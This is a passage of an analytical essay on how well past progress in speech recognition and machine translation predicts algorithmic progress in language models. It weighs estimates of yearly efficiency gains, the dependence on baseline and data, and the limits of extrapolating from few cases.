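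When a method's advantage grows with scale, a yearly rate of progress can reflect larger models rather than new methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, describes a hypothetical in which developers switched to the Transformer in 2018 and then only made their models larger. The approach of Ho and colleagues would still show methods improving every year, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would keep growing. The post disclaims expertise in training language models, but offers a guess that other improvements to the learning method since 2018 have reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

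The measured rate also depends on the older design chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same efficient variant of the Transformer. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to standard Transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as those. The size of the jump in translation similarly depended on the choice of baseline.

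The experiments have serious limits too. The 3,360-fold figure is extrapolated from small networks to training runs of 1.3 × 10²² operations. If the gap between the LSTM's and Transformer's exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the figure would fall to 485 or rise to 35,860, even if the curves still matched the loss measured at 10¹⁶ operations. The LSTM might also have done better with other settings, since researchers have published little about how to scale it up.

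Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 estimate, made a similar criticism of an earlier version of the paper. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he wrote that the earlier version extrapolated over five orders of magnitude. He still found the paper's argument persuasive enough to conclude that almost all existing estimates, including his own, were misleading.

### Better text as a separate input

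Ho now thinks that better training text explains much of what researchers had credited to algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and comparing the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest collection reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

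Patel and Han's grid shows how each recipe performs with each kind of text. Earlier work on speech and translation mostly lacked experiments like this. About 88% of the variation in scores came from the separate effects of recipe and text. In Koehn and Knowles's translation experiment, by contrast, the largest gain came from combining the neural method with more text. But Koehn and Knowles changed the amount of text, while Patel and Han mainly changed how carefully people had selected it.

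Multiplying the separate reductions in compute would give a factor of 44, but the newest recipe and text together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold in six years. Patel and Han also warn that small networks may benefit most from carefully selected text, because they have less room to store anything else.

The published rates of improvement therefore differ enormously:

| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | What it covers |
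|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | Recipes and text in small experiments |
| Gundlach and colleagues | about 2.1 times | Mainly design, extrapolated to 2023 compute |
| Ho and colleagues | about 3 times | Methods and text up to 2023 |
| Epoch AI | about 10 times (80% range: 2 to 50) | Ho's 2026 guess, including later training stages |

A rate of 1.57 times a year compounds to about 10-fold over five years, and a rate of 10 times a year compounds to 100,000-fold. The records of speech recognition and translation do not show which rate is closest to the true one, because so few developers of those systems reported how much compute they used.

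### Why the comparison may mislead

The strongest reason for caution is the small number of cases. The records allow a reasonable estimate of the size of only two changes of method, the switch to neural networks in speech recognition in 2011 and in translation in 2016. Neither produced a robust jump of a hundred years. But if half of all changes of method produced such a jump, there would still be a one-in-four chance of seeing none in two cases. The two cases are also not fully independent, because the same graphics processors made both possible.

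Speech recognition and machine translation share some of their history with language models. This is a reason to expect similar progress, but it also makes the two histories less independent as evidence. The Transformer's gain appears in both the translation record and the estimates for language models, so treating them as separate evidence would count one invention twice. The overlap has become much larger since 2023, because the leading systems for speech recognition and translation now contain large language models. Recent progress in translation is therefore partly progress in language models, and can't be used as independent evidence to predict it.

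The choice of fields also involves hindsight. People study speech recognition and translation because both eventually worked and left long records. A forecaster in 1970 might instead have picked a field that later stalled.

Other fields of computing give different base rates. Ho and colleagues review a study of more than 100 families of algorithms, in which 30% to 43% improved faster than hardware on medium-sized problems while many others stagnated. They also cite a test of programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. Programs from 2019 on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as old programs on new computers, which suggests that software and hardware contributed equally.

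The tasks also differ. A speech recogniser does one task, and its error rate can't fall below zero, so progress on a fixed test must eventually slow. A language model can also learn to write programs or solve mathematical problems, which word error rate and BLEU don't measure. Much of the recent improvement in language models has come from reinforcement learning after the main training on text. The speech and translation records contain little evidence about this stage, because most of the systems in them learned from existing human transcripts and translations.

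Budgets were also modest for most of the period, from Candide's fifteen workstations to the 96 graphics processors used for Google's neural system of 2016. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable AI models has grown about fourfold every year. With similar growth in investment, the long plateau on Switchboard might have been shorter. A base rate taken from those years could therefore be too low while budgets are growing fast and too high if spending later levels off.

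### What carries over

These objections are strongest against applying numbers from the two histories, such as the 8.5% average yearly fall in Switchboard errors, to language models. The case for applying some qualitative patterns is better, because researchers have since found them in language models by other means.

The best-supported prediction from the two histories is that returns diminish within a method. In Ho and colleagues' data, loss falls roughly with the twentieth root of compute, so halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute. Users may notice improvement sooner than this suggests, since a small fall in loss can bring a clear gain on a particular task. Improvements to the Transformer since 2017 also look like those from the later years of the statistical method, with many small gains that overlap when combined.

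A change of method can alter the slope, as Saphra and colleagues argued from the history of translation. Droppo and Elibol measured such a change in speech, and Gundlach and colleagues later measured one in text. In both cases, the Transformer's curve was steeper than the LSTM's.

Small experiments can therefore make a good method look worse than it is, as they did with neural translation. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some future designs might likewise do worse than current ones until someone trains them with a lot of compute. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that even a real breakthrough may need years of work before it fits existing hardware and software, and hybrid speech recognisers took about twenty years.

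Long extrapolations deserve the least trust. Newer methods soon made obsolete Moore's forecasts of how much speech near-perfect recognition would require. The estimates for language models are just as sensitive to the assumed curve. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats the influence of scale-dependent methods as only weak evidence against predicting future algorithmic progress from past progress.

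Recent scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, fit these patterns fairly well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice the earlier pace of about 8. Extending the earlier pace from GPT-4's 125.8 in March 2023 gives 154 for September 2026, 13 points below the actual best score of 167 reported in Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Over the shorter period from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, the newer pace gives 166, which is nearly right. The steady rise since 2024 is compatible with diminishing returns if developers kept multiplying their inputs, although Ho observed in February 2026 that training compute had not grown much in the previous year. But the faster pace began while the Transformer was still the dominant design, so forecasters who waited for a new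 kind of network before revising their trend would have missed the change.
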